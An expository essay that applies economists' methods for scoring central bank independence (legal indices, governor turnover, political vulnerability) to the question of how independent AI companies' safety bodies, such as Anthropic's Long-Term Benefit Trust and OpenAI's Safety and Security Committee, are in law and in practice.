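# Measuring the Legal and Actual Independence of AI Companies' Safety Bodies

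## What it means for a safety body to be independent

Some AI companies have set up safety bodies to oversee their safety decisions and put safety ahead of commercial pressure. These bodies are trusts, boards or committees, either inside the company or beside it. The two best known are Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Both companies call their body independent. Economists have spent decades measuring how independent central banks are, and political scientists have done the same for courts. Much of what they learned, including from their mistakes, applies to AI companies' safety bodies.

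Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and elect members of its board of directors. Anthropic announced in 2026 that the Trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board. The Trust thus oversees the directors, who oversee the company's leadership.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. As Anthropic explained when it announced the Trust in 2023, this form lets directors consider the public but leaves them accountable only to stockholders, who alone can elect, remove or sue them. Because a corporation can issue classes of stock with different rights, Anthropic addressed this by creating Class T, which only the Trust holds and which carries the right to elect directors.

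The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. It oversees the safety and security processes for developing and releasing OpenAI's models. OpenAI announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the SSC would become an "independent Board oversight committee" under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

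### Why delegate at all

An independent body's principal is the party whose pressure it must withstand. For a central bank this is the government, and for a safety body it is management, founders or investors. A principal may want a body it cannot command because of a problem that economists call time inconsistency, in which the best plan to announce today is no longer the best one to carry out later, and other people foresee this. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates the problem with a flood plain. A government would prefer that nobody built there, so it announces that it will build no levees. Once there are houses, however, protecting them is the sensible course, so people who foresee the levees build the houses. This can happen without anyone being foolish or corrupt, as long as the government is free to decide afresh each time. An AI developer that promises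 to hold back a dangerous model is in a similar position. Before training, the promise is easy to make and reassures staff, customers and regulators. Once the model is finished and a rival is about to release, breaking the promise may look best even to managers who meant it, and those who heard the promise discount it for that reason. Giving the decision to people who do not feel the same pressure to release could make the promise believable.

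This problem does not by itself justify an independent body. Kydland and Prescott suggested that Congress legislate monetary rules that would take effect only after a two-year delay, and Debelle and Fischer pointed out in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be* that a technical office can apply a fixed rule without any independence. The economist Kenneth Rogoff made the case for delegation. He argued that because a central bank has to respond to shocks, the government should appoint a banker who dislikes inflation more than most people do and leave that banker room for judgement. Decisions about new AI models seem closer to the situation Rogoff described, since nobody can write down in advance what each model will be able to do.

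McCallum (1995), in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, objected that a contract between government and central bank only relocates the motive to break a promise on inflation, because a government that would have broken the promise can also decline to enforce the contract. *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) opens with a children's story that makes much the same point. Frog puts a tied box of cookies on a high shelf so that he and Toad will stop eating them, and Toad points out that they can climb the ladder. But the shelf does slow them down. In a model by the economist Susanne Lohmann, which Debelle and Fischer discuss, the government can overrule its central banker but incurs a loss if it does. In equilibrium it never overrules the banker, but the threat makes the banker respond more strongly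 to large shocks. How much a principal gains by delegating a decision therefore depends on how hard it is to take the decision back.

### A relation with three parts

A claim that a safety body is independent should specify whom it is independent of, for which decisions, and what protects that independence. A body is independent of a principal, for a given kind of decision, to the extent that two conditions hold. Its members decide by their own judgement even when the principal wants something else, and the principal is kept from punishing them or undoing the arrangement by a rule, a norm or the consequences it would face.

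The first part comes from political scientist Charles Cameron's *Judicial Independence* (2002), which defines a judge's independence as always relative to a particular actor, such as the executive, the legislature or a wealthy individual. This matters for a safety body because a rule against members owning company stock weakens the influence of investors' returns but doesn't address members' loyalty to the founder who recruited them.

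Cameron concluded that formal guarantees are neither necessary nor sufficient to protect independence. Argentine presidents fired high court justices at will although the law forbade it, while scholars of the English constitution have long argued that shared norms can sustain the rule of law without such guarantees. In his account, written protections work by drawing a bright line, so that voters can tell when an executive has crossed it and punish the offence. A company has no voters, so its employees, customers and regulators, and the press, would have to punish violations instead, and they can do so only if they learn of them.

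A safety body's de jure independence, as written in a law, charter, trust agreement or contract, can differ from its de facto independence, which is how independent it is in practice. Cukierman and colleagues gave two reasons why the law alone is a misleading measure of a central bank's independence. Laws are incomplete because drafters cannot foresee every dispute over who decides, so tradition or power politics settles the rest. And even where a law is explicit, people may not follow it. A central bank's actual independence also depends on its informal arrangements with the government, the quality of its research department and the personalities of key people, none of which appear in the statute.

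### Goals and means

Monetary economics has a standard way to classify a central bank's independence by the decisions it covers. In Debelle and Fischer's terms, a bank has goal independence when it may set the final aims of policy, such as by deciding that stable output matters more than stable prices. It has instrument independence when it may choose the means to its aims, whoever set them. In 1994, when they wrote, the Reserve Bank of New Zealand had only instrument independence, because it chose its own methods but a contract with the government fixed its aims. The US Federal Reserve had instrument independence and, because its mandate was vague, considerable goal independence. A bank ordered to achieve a given growth rate of the money supply would have neither.

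Debelle and Fischer wanted the political process to set the central bank's goal and the bank to choose the means. Debelle defended the same division in 2017 in *Central Bank Independence in Retrospect*. Debelle and Fischer had modest statistical support for their view. Across 17 industrialised countries, inflation tended to be lower where the law named monetary stability as a goal, and where the bank could set its own discount rate and did not have to finance the government. Rules on appointments and on relations with the government showed no significant link to inflation. But with so few countries, the estimates were imprecise when the analysis included all three factors together.

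For a safety body, the goal is the amount of risk the company will accept, and the instruments include tests, delays and votes on directors. The argument for leaving the goal to the principal is weaker than it is for a central bank. An elected government has a claim to decide how a country should trade inflation against jobs, but management has no comparable claim to decide how much danger the public should bear. If managers can loosen the risk threshold whenever a model fails it, they also never need to overrule the safety body. A broad mandate can leave the goal open to interpretation too. Anthropic's charter commits the company to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity, and whoever interprets such a broad purpose is in effect setting the goal.

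### What independence is not

An independent body can be incompetent or wrong. Cameron quotes David Scott Yamanishi's objection that being a judge does not compel a person to favour property rights, so freeing judges from pressure protects investors only if the judges already favour those rights. A safety committee free of management will likewise act on its members' views, whether those views are good or bad.

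Power is harder to separate from independence. *An Evaluation of Cross-National Measures of Judicial Independence* (Ríos-Figueroa and Staton, 2012) distinguishes autonomy, where a judge's decisions reflect her sincere view of the case, from influence, where those decisions also determine what happens. Officials may ignore an autonomous judge. Some scholars, including Cameron, define independence in terms of power over the outcome. For a safety body, it seems better to reserve the word for autonomy and measure power separately, because an advisory panel that speaks freely but is ignored needs a different remedy from one whose members are afraid to use their veto.

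Accountability is compatible with independence, and Debelle called it the "very bedrock" of central bank independence in a democracy. A body can explain its decisions and answer for the results afterwards without taking instructions beforehand. In 1994 the Federal Reserve and Germany's Bundesbank both had instrument independence, although only the Federal Reserve had to account for itself to the legislature. Accountability can still threaten independence when it includes dismissal for poor results. A principal who also decides what counts as a poor result can use dismissal to punish an unwelcome decision.

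Independence is hardest to measure when the safety body agrees with its principal. Cameron gives an example of a judge and two outside actors that also applies to a safety committee, management and investors. If all three want a release and it goes ahead, an observer can't tell who decided. If the committee and management want a delay, investors want a release, and the company delays, then investors did not control the outcome, but either the committee or management may have. The committee shows independence from management only when the two disagree and the company does what the committee wanted, and even then one case is weak evidence.

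### Three invented committees

Suppose that three AI companies each have a committee that reviews new models before release.

The captured committee is not independent of management over releases, even though it has full legal powers, including a veto, long fixed terms and its own budget. It has never objected. Its members approve models they privately think unsafe because they hope for consulting work and board seats that the chief executive can arrange. Judges can face similar incentives. Cameron cites research showing that Japanese judges who ruled against the government had less successful careers, and that English appeal judges who consistently took antigovernment positions were less likely to reach the highest court.

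The like-minded committee has never objected either, because management shares its views and submits only models that its members consider safe. From outside, its record is identical to the captured committee's. Whether it is independent depends on what would happen in a serious disagreement, and there has not been one yet. Cameron gives some reason for doubt, because he argues that a legislature has little cause to control judges whose rulings it expects to like, so a court may keep its independence only as long as it does not use it. He cites DeFigueiredo and Tiller's finding that when one party took unified control of the US Congress after a period of divided or opposing control, it repeatedly enlarged the federal judiciary, which let it fill the new seats with its own people. A new chief executive or lead investor would put this committee to a similar test.

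Suppose a safety committee objects often and management has given way each time, but management can abolish the committee next week. Its members have exercised independent judgement so far, but no formal rule protects them when they next object to something management badly wants. An unwritten norm might protect them, if abolishing the committee would drive senior staff to resign. The objections may also be trivial. Ríos-Figueroa and Staton warn that a court that hardly constrains the government can look powerful if it chooses its cases well, since governments readily comply with rulings that require little of them. A committee could build up the same kind of record by delaying minor features and letting flagship models through.

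### Indicators, reliability and validity

A count of objections would rank the exposed committee first and tie the other two at zero. Such a count is an indicator, an observable quantity that stands in for something that can't be observed directly. Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, describe four levels of measurement. The first is the background concept, which is everything people might mean by independence. A researcher narrows this to a systematized concept, usually an explicit definition, then chooses indicators for it, and finally scores each case. If the three-part definition is the systematized concept, one indicator might be "members serve fixed terms", and each committee would score 1 or 0 on it.

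An indicator is reliable when repeated scoring gives the same result, for example when two coders reading the same charter agree. It is valid when it measures what it is meant to measure. Adcock and Collier treat unreliability as random error and invalidity as systematic error, which skews scores consistently in one direction, though they note that some methodologists refuse to call a score valid if it contains much of either. The count of objections is highly reliable, since anyone with the minutes can reproduce it. It is an invalid measure of independence because a low count could mean either that the company has captured the body or that the body agrees with the company, and because trivial objections raise the count.

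Scores based on charters carry a similar risk. The CWN index, which Cukierman and colleagues built from central bank laws, uses only the written text to limit subjective judgements. But Ríos-Figueroa and Staton point out that researchers who score formal rules want to measure the incentives those rules create, which can't be observed directly in the text. When the two compared 13 cross-national measures of judicial independence, the de jure measures correlated weakly at best with the de facto ones, and sometimes negatively. The de facto measures performed better, though their errors were larger in underdeveloped states, where data were also more likely to be missing. Adcock and Collier recommend treating any interpretation of a score as a tentative claim that needs its own supporting evidence. For a safety body with a strong charter, that evidence has to come from how its members and its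 principal behave when they disagree.

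## How an index turns a legal charter into a score

To build a legal independence index, researchers ask the same questions of every charter, give each answer a number, and combine the numbers into one score. Cukierman and colleagues did this for the central bank laws of up to 72 countries, scoring each country separately for four periods between 1950 and 1989. They coded only narrow and fairly precise features of each law. Their CWN index has been the field's standard since.

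### Sixteen questions in four groups

Four of the 16 variables concern the governor: the length of the term, who appoints the governor, who can dismiss the governor and on what grounds, and whether the governor may hold another government post. Each variable gets a score from 0 to 1. A term of more than eight years scores 1, a term of five years scores 0.5, and a term that is under four years or lasts only as long as the appointer likes scores 0. The dismissal variable has seven possible scores. A law with no provision for dismissal scores 1, one that allows dismissal only for reasons unrelated to policy scores 0.83, and one that lets the executive dismiss the governor unconditionally scores 0.

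Three variables cover policy formulation: who formulates monetary policy, who has the final word when the bank and the government disagree, and whether the bank actively helps draw up the government's budget. The score for the final word runs from 1, if the bank prevails on matters the law defines as its objectives, to 0, if the executive always prevails.

A single variable covers the bank's objectives. A law scores 1 if price stability is the main or only goal and the bank has the final word when other government aims conflict with it. It scores 0.4 if price stability stands beside a goal that may conflict with it, such as full employment, and 0 if the law lists goals but leaves price stability out. The variable measures how single-mindedly the law directs the bank to fight inflation, and Cukierman and colleagues acknowledged that it does not measure freedom from government. A narrow mandate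 takes away the bank's goal independence, meaning its freedom to choose its own goals, so a law can score higher by restricting the bank.

The other eight variables concern lending to the government. A government that can borrow freely from its central bank can pay its bills with newly created money, which pushes up prices. Coders therefore give higher scores to laws that limit direct loans (called advances) and lending through securities, that let the bank set the terms, and that restrict who may borrow. Four minor variables cover how the law expresses its lending limit, how soon loans fall due, what interest they carry, and whether the bank may buy bonds directly from the government.

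### One central bank's score

The 16 answers become one number in two steps. The first reduces them to eight components. The governor component, G, is the plain average of its four answers. In the policy component, P, the final word in a conflict counts for half and the other two answers for a quarter each. Objectives (O), advances (A), securitised lending (S), terms of lending (T) and permitted borrowers (B) each stand alone, and R is the average of the four minor lending variables. The second step is a weighted sum:

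Legal independence = 0.20G + 0.15P + 0.15O + 0.15A + 0.10S + 0.10T + 0.05B + 0.10R

If a law doesn't address a question, the index spreads that question's weight proportionally across the others. Cukierman and colleagues chose the weights they considered most plausible.

West Germany's Bundesbank had the highest score of the 1980s. Its governor served for more than eight years and the law had no provision for dismissal, but it did not bar the governor from holding another government office. The full calculation follows.

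| Component | Scores of the answers | Component value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | 1.00, 0.75, 1.00, 0.00 | 0.6875 | 0.20 | 0.1375 |
| Policy formulation | 0.67, 1.00, 0.00 | 0.6675 | 0.15 | 0.1001 |
| Objectives | 1.00 | 1.0000 | 0.15 | 0.1500 |
| Advances | 0.67 | 0.6700 | 0.15 | 0.1005 |
| Securitised lending | 0.67 | 0.6700 | 0.10 | 0.0670 |
| Terms of lending | 0.67 | 0.6700 | 0.10 | 0.0670 |
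| Permitted borrowers | 0.33 | 0.3300 | 0.05 | 0.0165 |
| Minor lending rules | 1.00, 1.00, 0.25, 0.00 | 0.5625 | 0.10 | 0.0563 |
| Total | | | 1.00 | 0.6949 |

This rounds to the published score of 0.69. Switzerland followed with 0.64 and Austria with 0.61. The United States scored 0.48, and Poland came last with 0.10. Industrial and developing countries had almost the same median score, 0.33 and 0.34. This is a first reason for caution, since few observers would have called the two groups' central banks equally independent in practice.

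### A simpler count

A year earlier, the economists Vittorio Grilli, Donato Masciandaro and Guido Tabellini had published an index for 18 advanced economies (the GMT index) that is easier for a coder to apply. It has 15 criteria, nearly all of them yes-or-no, and the score is the total number of points. The maximum is 16 because a central bank earns two points if it has no responsibility for supervising commercial banks.

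Eight criteria make up political independence. A bank earns a point for each of these:

- the government has no part in appointing the governor
- the governor's term is longer than five years
- the government has no part in appointing the rest of the board
- the other board members' terms are longer than five years
- no government representative has to sit on the board
- monetary policy needs no government approval
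- the law makes monetary stability one of the bank's goals
- the law strengthens the bank's hand in a conflict with the government

The other seven make up economic independence, which concerns the bank's tools. Four cover whether the bank's credit to the government is automatic, at market interest rates, temporary and limited in amount. The remaining three cover whether the bank buys newly issued government debt, sets its own policy rate and supervises banks. *A New Measure of Central Bank Independence* (Adrian, Khan and Menand, 2024) reports that Germany scored 13 on the original index, while New Zealand and Portugal scored 3.

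The GMT index has no question about dismissal, so a governor whom the president could dismiss at any time might still get full marks for political independence. The CWN index covers dismissal but has no questions about board members other than the governor. That would be a serious omission for a safety body, where several members share the decision.

### Later indices

Ana Carolina Garriga kept the 16 CWN variables and extended the coverage. According to *Trends in central bank independence* (Romelli 2024), her 2016 dataset spans 188 countries from 1970 to 2012 and records 241 reforms that changed a country's score. Yearly data let researchers compare the same country before and after a reform, which is hard to do with one score per decade.

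Davide Romelli, an economist at Trinity College Dublin, changed the questions as well. His extended index has 42 questions in six groups: the governor and board (14), monetary policy and conflicts (5), objectives (1), lending to the government (8), financial independence (12), and reporting and disclosure (2). He averages the answers within each group and then averages the six groups. The financial questions include who approves the bank's budget and who must restore its capital after losses. In *Notes on the Central Bank Independence* (2024), Romelli explains the reporting questions by arguing that a bank that publishes certified accounts runs less risk of capture by the executive.

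Adrian and Khan, of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and Menand, a law professor at Columbia University, went the other way and cut the list to ten yes-or-no metrics. Several of these are composites that a law passes only by meeting every condition. A governor counts as independent only if all of the following hold:

- the term is longer than the electoral cycle
- someone outside the executive has a part in the appointment
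- government officials can dismiss the governor only for cause, and not over policy
- the post is paid
- the governor cannot hold another high executive position

The remaining metrics cover the governing body, the budget, monetary policy, the primary objective, long-term and short-term lending to the government, the bank's own finances, lending outside the financial system, and the powers of state auditors.

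To weight the metrics, Adrian and colleagues asked senior officials at 193 monetary authorities to rate each one from 0 ("should not be considered") to 5 ("critical"). They received 87 responses, including 37 from general counsels or heads of legal departments and 20 from governors. Financial independence ranked highest, with 64 respondents calling it critical, but the CWN index has no variable for it.

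The ten metrics, applied to 151 monetary authorities, give lower scores than the older indices do. About 58 per cent of the authorities can set monetary policy independently of the executive, but only 25 per cent have an independent governor by the composite test, and 17 per cent have an independent governing body.

### The trend since 1950

Central banks' legal independence has risen almost everywhere. Romelli's data cover 155 countries and run to September 2023. The average on his extended index rose only from 0.44 in the 1950s to 0.46 in the 1980s, then climbed to 0.51 in the 1990s, 0.61 in the 2000s and 0.67 for 2018 to 2023. The CWN index, recalculated from the same laws, rose from 0.39 to 0.68 over the whole period. Legislators changed central bank laws more than 2,000 times between 1923 and 2023, but only 370 of these reforms changed the extended index, with 279 raising it and 91 lowering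 it. Reform slowed between 2010 and 2015 and then picked up. From 2016 onwards, Romelli counts 35 increases and 7 decreases, while prominent politicians were openly attacking central banks over interest rates.

The objectives group grew most, more than doubling since 1950, so part of this rise reflects narrower mandates rather than better protection from governments. Some of the decreases after the 2008 financial crisis came from laws that gave central banks a role in supervising commercial banks, which Romelli's coding counts against independence. Low-income countries now score almost as high on average as rich ones, largely because a single reform in 2010 raised the score of the Central Bank of West African States, which several countries share, from 0.36 to 0.81.

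### What the scores predict

Economists built these indices to test whether independent central banks deliver lower inflation. Cukierman and colleagues measured inflation as the share of its value that money loses in a year, D = π/(1 + π), where π is the inflation rate. Inflation of 100 per cent halves the value of money, so D is 0.5. Using D keeps a few countries with runaway inflation from dominating the result. Each observation was one country in one period, and the regression also included the period and how often governors changed.

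In industrial countries, more legal independence went with lower inflation. The coefficient was −0.06 with a t-statistic of −2.54, across 79 observations. (Chance alone would rarely produce a t-statistic beyond about 2 in either direction.) The gap between West Germany's score of 0.69 and Belgium's 0.17 therefore corresponds to a difference in D of about 0.03, or three percentage points of money's value each year. Excluding Iceland, which had the highest inflation in the group, strengthened the t-statistic to −4.32.

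In developing countries, the relation between legal independence and inflation disappeared. The coefficient was 0.01 with a t-statistic of 0.11, across 135 observations, and the turnover of governors predicted inflation better. Argentina scored 0.40 in the 1980s, above the median, while its money lost about three quarters of its value each year. Japan scored 0.18 and had some of the lowest inflation in the sample. Cukierman and colleagues attributed this to Japan's finance ministry, which had strong influence over the bank and was unusually hostile to inflation. The Bank of Japan therefore had little reason to resist the ministry, just as a safety committee has little reason to resist managers who share its views.

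The result for industrial countries came almost entirely from one part of the index, the limits on lending. An index built only from those limits predicted inflation about as well as the full one, while the variables on the governor, policy formulation and objectives added nothing significant. Debelle and Fischer's smaller study had similarly found no significant link between appointment rules and inflation. These findings suggest that a hard prohibition on what the bank may do for its principal works better than rules about who becomes governor. The mechanism is uncertain, however, even for industrial countries, where the correlation is fairly solid. If lending limits hold inflation down by restricting loans to the government, the legal index should also predict how fast those loans grow, and it did not do so significantly, even in that group.

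Later work has not settled the matter. Banaian (2008), in *Measuring Central Bank Independence*, reran a study of former planned economies by Cukierman and two co-authors. With 31 observations, the CWN-style index had the expected negative sign but a p-value of 0.14, so chance alone would produce a link at least this strong about one time in seven. A single yes-or-no variable, whether the law gave the bank final authority over its stated objectives, did about as well, with a p-value of 0.11. When Banaian let the effect vary with how far a country had liberalised its economy, the yes-or-no variable became significant, but only in the countries that had liberalised less, which was the opposite of what Cukierman and his co-authors had expected.

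*More effective than we thought*, a 2020 paper by Garriga and Rodriguez, reached a more favourable conclusion about developing countries. Adrian and colleagues left the link between their index and inflation to a later paper. On this evidence, a high legal score predicts low inflation modestly well in countries where officials generally follow the law, and unreliably elsewhere.

### When coders disagree

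Two teams can read the same statute and score it differently. In 1998 the economist Gabriel Mangano compared the CWN and GMT indices, which share only nine characteristics. *Central Bank Independence* (Pearlman and Sarantis, 2009) reports that the scores agreed in only one of the 17 countries both teams had analysed, and on only one of the criteria. In nearly 60 per cent of the countries, the teams disagreed about whether the law allowed the central bank to buy government debt directly from the government, which ought to be a plain question of law.

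Researchers usually document their coding so that others can check it. Pearlman and Sarantis recoded both indices for 90 countries and recorded which article of each law supported each score. They and their research assistant, Jonathan Riley, settled disagreements by discussion and, if necessary, by majority vote. Riley also wrote to Cukierman about discrepancies in a later set of CWN scores, and Cukierman conceded most of them. For the IMF index, two research officers scored the laws and cross-checked each other's work.

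Documentation catches mistakes, but it can't resolve disagreements over what independence is. German law let a government representative attend the Bundesbank's board without a vote. Under the original GMT rule, a bank loses a point for any government representative. Pearlman and Sarantis thought this absurd given the Bundesbank's record on inflation, and awarded the point if the representative could not vote. Romelli's coding does the same. Under the IMF rules, a board with a government official on it is not independent, even if the official cannot vote. These coders could all agree about what the statute contains and still score it differently. It is also a little worrying that Pearlman and Sarantis partly justified their choice by the bank's success against inflation, because an index adjusted to fit the outcome is no longer a fair test of what causes it.

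### Whose weights?

Lending rules determine half of the CWN score, while who formulates monetary policy counts for less than 4 per cent. Critics call such weights arbitrary. The paper that introduced the GMT index also describes any way of combining its attributes as "unavoidably arbitrary", and simply adds them up.

Equal weights do not solve the problem, because the result still depends on how the researcher groups the questions. In Romelli's index, the one question on objectives makes up a sixth of the score, while the rule on dismissing the governor makes up about 1.2 per cent because it is one of 14 questions in its group. The same rule counts for 5 per cent in the CWN index and nothing in the GMT index. Adrian and colleagues point out that merging Romelli's groups on finance and on reporting would halve the weight of each.

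Cukierman and colleagues argued that the choice of weights hardly matters, because equal weights gave similar scores and regression results. This check is only partly reassuring, because lending carries at least half the weight in both schemes. Its share is 50 per cent in the original scheme and rises to 62.5 per cent under equal weights, because five of the eight components concern lending. Banaian notes that principal components, a statistical technique that derives weights from how the variables move together, puts most of the weight on just three variables.

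Another reply is to replace the researcher's opinion with that of practitioners, as the IMF survey does. But central bankers have an interest in their own autonomy, which may be why they put control of their own finances first. They also rated everything highly, with averages of only about 4.1 to 4.7 out of 5 (calculated from the published shares of responses), so weights proportional to the ratings would be almost equal. Adrian and colleagues left open whether their weighting differs significantly from an equal one. A survey about safety bodies would probably have the same problem, since respondents lose nothing by calling every safeguard critical.

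Banaian also objects to the scales themselves. Scoring the final word in a conflict as 1, 0.8, 0.6 and so on assumes that each step down removes the same amount of independence, which nobody has shown. In earlier work, he and William Luksetich found better inflation performance only among banks at the top of that scale, which suggests a threshold rather than a gradual effect.

### A sum can hide a fatal gap

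When an index adds up scores, a high score on one provision can offset a low score on another. If West German law had let the government dismiss the Bundesbank's governor at will, the dismissal variable would have fallen from 1 to 0, the governor component would have lost a quarter of a point, and the total would have dropped from 0.69 to 0.64. The Bundesbank would still have ranked near the top of the table, level with Switzerland, even though the government could have immediately dismissed a governor who defied it.

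Denmark's central bank comes close to being a real example of a bank that scores well despite a weakly protected governor. One or two members of the executive appointed the governor, who had no protected term and could hold other government offices. The legislature could dismiss the governor unconditionally. Denmark scored 0.08 out of 1 on the governor component, but its overall score was 0.50, fourth among the industrial countries, because its law banned advances to the government and gave the bank the final word in conflicts.

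The composite metrics in the IMF index are meant to keep a strong provision from making up for a weak one. Long terms add nothing to the score if the executive can remove the governor at will, and protection from removal adds nothing if the term lasts a year. But a law that fails one of five conditions gets the same zero as a law that fails all five, so an improvement may not raise the score until all five are met. Banaian would rank banks by their most important feature first, which is one of several alternatives to adding scores. If a safety body's scores were simply added, a long list of minor safeguards could outweigh a clause that lets management dissolve the body.

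### Silent and misleading statutes

Gaps in central bank laws leave disputes unsettled in practice and also make the laws harder to score. Many laws have no separate rule for resolving conflicts between bank and government, and for these the coders relied on their impression of the law as a whole. This is a considerable exception to the rule of coding only precise features, and it affects the variable that makes up half of the policy component. Even the Bundesbank's scores are odd. It gets 0.67 for formulating monetary policy, which corresponds to a bank that "participates, but has little influence", but a full 1 for the final word.

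Cukierman and colleagues defended the legal score as a measure only of how much independence legislators meant to grant, and said separate indicators could show what happened in practice. They also published a total only where the components they could score carried at least 70 per cent of the weight. Asking the institution instead is not obviously better. When Adrian and colleagues compared the statutes with a survey of central banks, they found several banks that named price stability as their primary objective although the law suggested otherwise. An organisation's description of its own mandate is therefore a poor substitute for the legal text, and the same caution applies to a company's announcement about its safety body.

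### A common cause

The most damaging objection is that legal independence may not cause the low inflation it correlates with. The economist Adam Posen argued in 1993 that a country grants its central bank legal independence only when a political coalition wants stable money. Such a coalition would also press for low inflation directly, so the strict law and the low inflation could both come from the same preferences, even if the law itself had no effect. Banaian and Luksetich found that countries with more economic freedom, and especially more secure property rights, tended to choose more independent central banks, which gives some support to the idea that institutions reflect the society that chose them. James Forder objected in 1998 that a statute matters only if it changes how people behave, and that scoring its text means assuming that it does.

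Cukierman and colleagues argued that charters change so rarely that inflation in a given decade is unlikely to have determined the law in force at the time. This addresses the concern that inflation shaped the law, but not Posen's argument, because a coalition for stable money can last as long as a charter. Comparing countries before and after a reform is a better test, and Romelli's data cover hundreds of reforms. One early attempt, a 2003 study of 23 rich countries by Daunfeldt and de Luna, favoured the sceptics. Pearlman and Sarantis report that it found price stability came before greater independence.

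Posen's argument implies that comparing institutions won't let us separate a charter's effect from the wishes of the people who wrote it. Founders who care about safety will tend both to write a strong charter and to run a cautious company, so the charter will rarely constrain them while they remain in charge. Legal independence may still matter later, because a law passed by a strong coalition may make its policies harder to reverse once the coalition weakens. A better test of a charter's effect would be a company whose leaders or investors have changed while its charter has stayed the same.

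## Governor turnover and other measures of independence in practice

A central bank's charter can stay the same while its governors change, so economists who doubted that legal scores captured independence in practice began to count how often governors were replaced. The turnover rate is the number of departures from an office divided by the number of years observed. Later measures covered when and why governors left, who replaced them, and how much pressure politicians put on governors.

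### Counting departures

Cukierman and colleagues obtained the dates from the central banks and calculated turnover rates for 1950 to 1989. Iceland had the lowest rate, at 0.034 changes a year, because its governor changed once in 29 years. Argentina had the highest, at 0.93 changes a year, or about 37 changes in 40 years, with an average tenure of 13 months.

Argentine law gave the governor a four-year term, which implies a turnover rate of 0.25 a year. But every governor followed a custom of offering to resign whenever the government, or even just the finance minister, changed. Someone coding the statute could not have known this. Legal terms were a poor guide elsewhere too. Cukierman and colleagues found that the legal term and the decade together explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in actual turnover.

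When counting governors, Pearlman and Sarantis ignored acting governors, who usually serve for an interim period, and counted a governor reappointed for a second or third term only once. These rules are reasonable, but ignoring acting governors could hide cases where a government keeps a temporary appointee waiting for a permanent post, which gives the appointee good reason to please the government.

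The turnover rate also depends on the period chosen. Ibnouzahir and Hefnaoui (2026), in *De Jure or De Facto Central Bank Independence?*, calculated a separate rate for each governor of Morocco's central bank. Ahmed Bennani's four years gave 1/4, or 0.25, and Abdellatif Jouahri's 21 years gave 1/21, or 0.048, although Jouahri had not left when the data ended. If we treat 1988 to 2024 as one period, there were two changes in 37 years, a rate of 0.05. Over a period as short as Bennani's, a single departure changes the score from perfect to worrying. This is a serious limitation for any body that is only a few years old, including the AI companies' safety bodies.

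### The threshold

Cukierman and colleagues expected independence to decline seriously once governor turnover passed a threshold somewhere between 0.2 and 0.25 changes a year, or an average tenure of four to five years. In most countries the electoral cycle lasts at least four years, so a governor with a shorter tenure will usually leave before the government does. The government can then choose a successor who will do what it wants. Such a governor also has little reason to begin policies that take longer than an election cycle to show results.

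A governor who outlasts several governments may build a reputation that makes politicians reluctant to confront them. Cukierman and colleagues also described how a government can exploit such a reputation by appointing someone known for independence, enjoying the public's trust for a while, and then using up that trust by pushing for easy money. They gave the example of Arthur Burns, who chaired the US Federal Reserve (the Fed) for most of the 1970s.

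The threshold came from this reasoning about elections, and the data support it only weakly. Cukierman and colleagues estimated the effect of turnover on inflation separately above and below 0.25, and found coefficients of 0.27 above it and 0.20 below it. The estimate for the high range was much more precise (t-statistic 6.27, against 1.86), but the two coefficients are too close to show a clear break. The electoral argument does not carry over directly to a company, which has no regular elections.

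### Turnover and inflation

All the industrial countries had turnover of 0.2 or less, while more than half of the developing countries had higher turnover. Developing countries with higher turnover tended to have higher inflation. In the same 135 observations that showed no effect of the legal index, the coefficient on turnover was 0.28, with a t-statistic of 4.80. The outcome was again D, the share of its value that money loses in a year. On this estimate, money in a country with Argentina's turnover of 0.93 would lose about 20 percentage points more of its value each year than money in a country with turnover of 0.2.

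In industrial countries, the coefficient relating governor turnover to inflation was slightly negative, mainly because Iceland had the lowest turnover and the highest inflation. Without Iceland, the two were unrelated.

Cukierman and colleagues also tested whether the problem was turnover itself or disregard for the law. They divided each governor's actual time in office by the legal term. This ratio predicted inflation when used alone, but was no longer significant once turnover was included. Frequent changes of governor seem to matter more than violations of the legal term.

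The link between turnover and inflation depends heavily on the countries with extreme inflation. The economists Jakob de Haan and Willem Kooi collected turnover rates for 82 developing countries in the 1980s and found a relation with inflation only when their sample included high-inflation countries. In the 1992 tables, Singapore changed governors at a rate of 0.6 and South Korea at 0.5 in the 1980s, well above the threshold, but their inflation averaged 3 and 8 per cent. Israel and Yugoslavia had turnover of only 0.2 and inflation above 70 per cent. Turnover seems to be useful for identifying central banks in severe trouble but of little use for comparing the rest.

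### Departures after a change of government

There is more reason to suspect political interference when a governor leaves soon after a new government arrives than when one leaves at another time. In 1995, Alex Cukierman and Steven Webb used this idea to build an index of political vulnerability, the share of political transitions followed within six months by a change of governor. If a country has had eight changes of government, and the governor was replaced within six months after two of them, its vulnerability is 2/8, or 0.25.

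In Ibnouzahir and Hefnaoui's summary of the results, nearly a quarter of political transitions led to a new governor within six months. The share was higher in developing countries, and it exceeded 60 per cent after major transitions in countries that alternated between democracy and authoritarian rule. It was close to zero in the United States and Germany. If governors served five years on average and left at random times, only about one in ten six-month periods would include a departure, so politics probably explains many of the changes that followed transitions.

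Political vulnerability is still an imperfect measure of independence. If one government stays in power for decades, there are no transitions to count, however tightly it controls the bank. A new government may also keep the old governor because he is compliant. And where the governor's legal term expires just after elections, routine departures will look political. For a company, the equivalent of a political transition would be a new chief executive or controlling investor, and most companies have too few of these changes to calculate a meaningful percentage.

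### Asking specialists

Cukierman and colleagues also sent monetary policy specialists at various central banks a questionnaire about how things worked in practice. They received enough answers to score 23 countries for the 1980s. Actual limits on lending to the government and the bank's role in giving subsidised credit each made up 20 per cent of the score. The use of policy targets and the actual priority of price stability made up 15 per cent each. The other three topics, worth 10 per cent each, were how far the governor's tenure overlapped with the politicians', who controlled the bank's finances, and who won conflicts.

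The question on conflicts is the most useful for a safety body because it covers what happened when the bank and the government disagreed. A bank scored 1 if it had clearly won some of these disputes, 0 if the government had won them all, and 0.5 otherwise.

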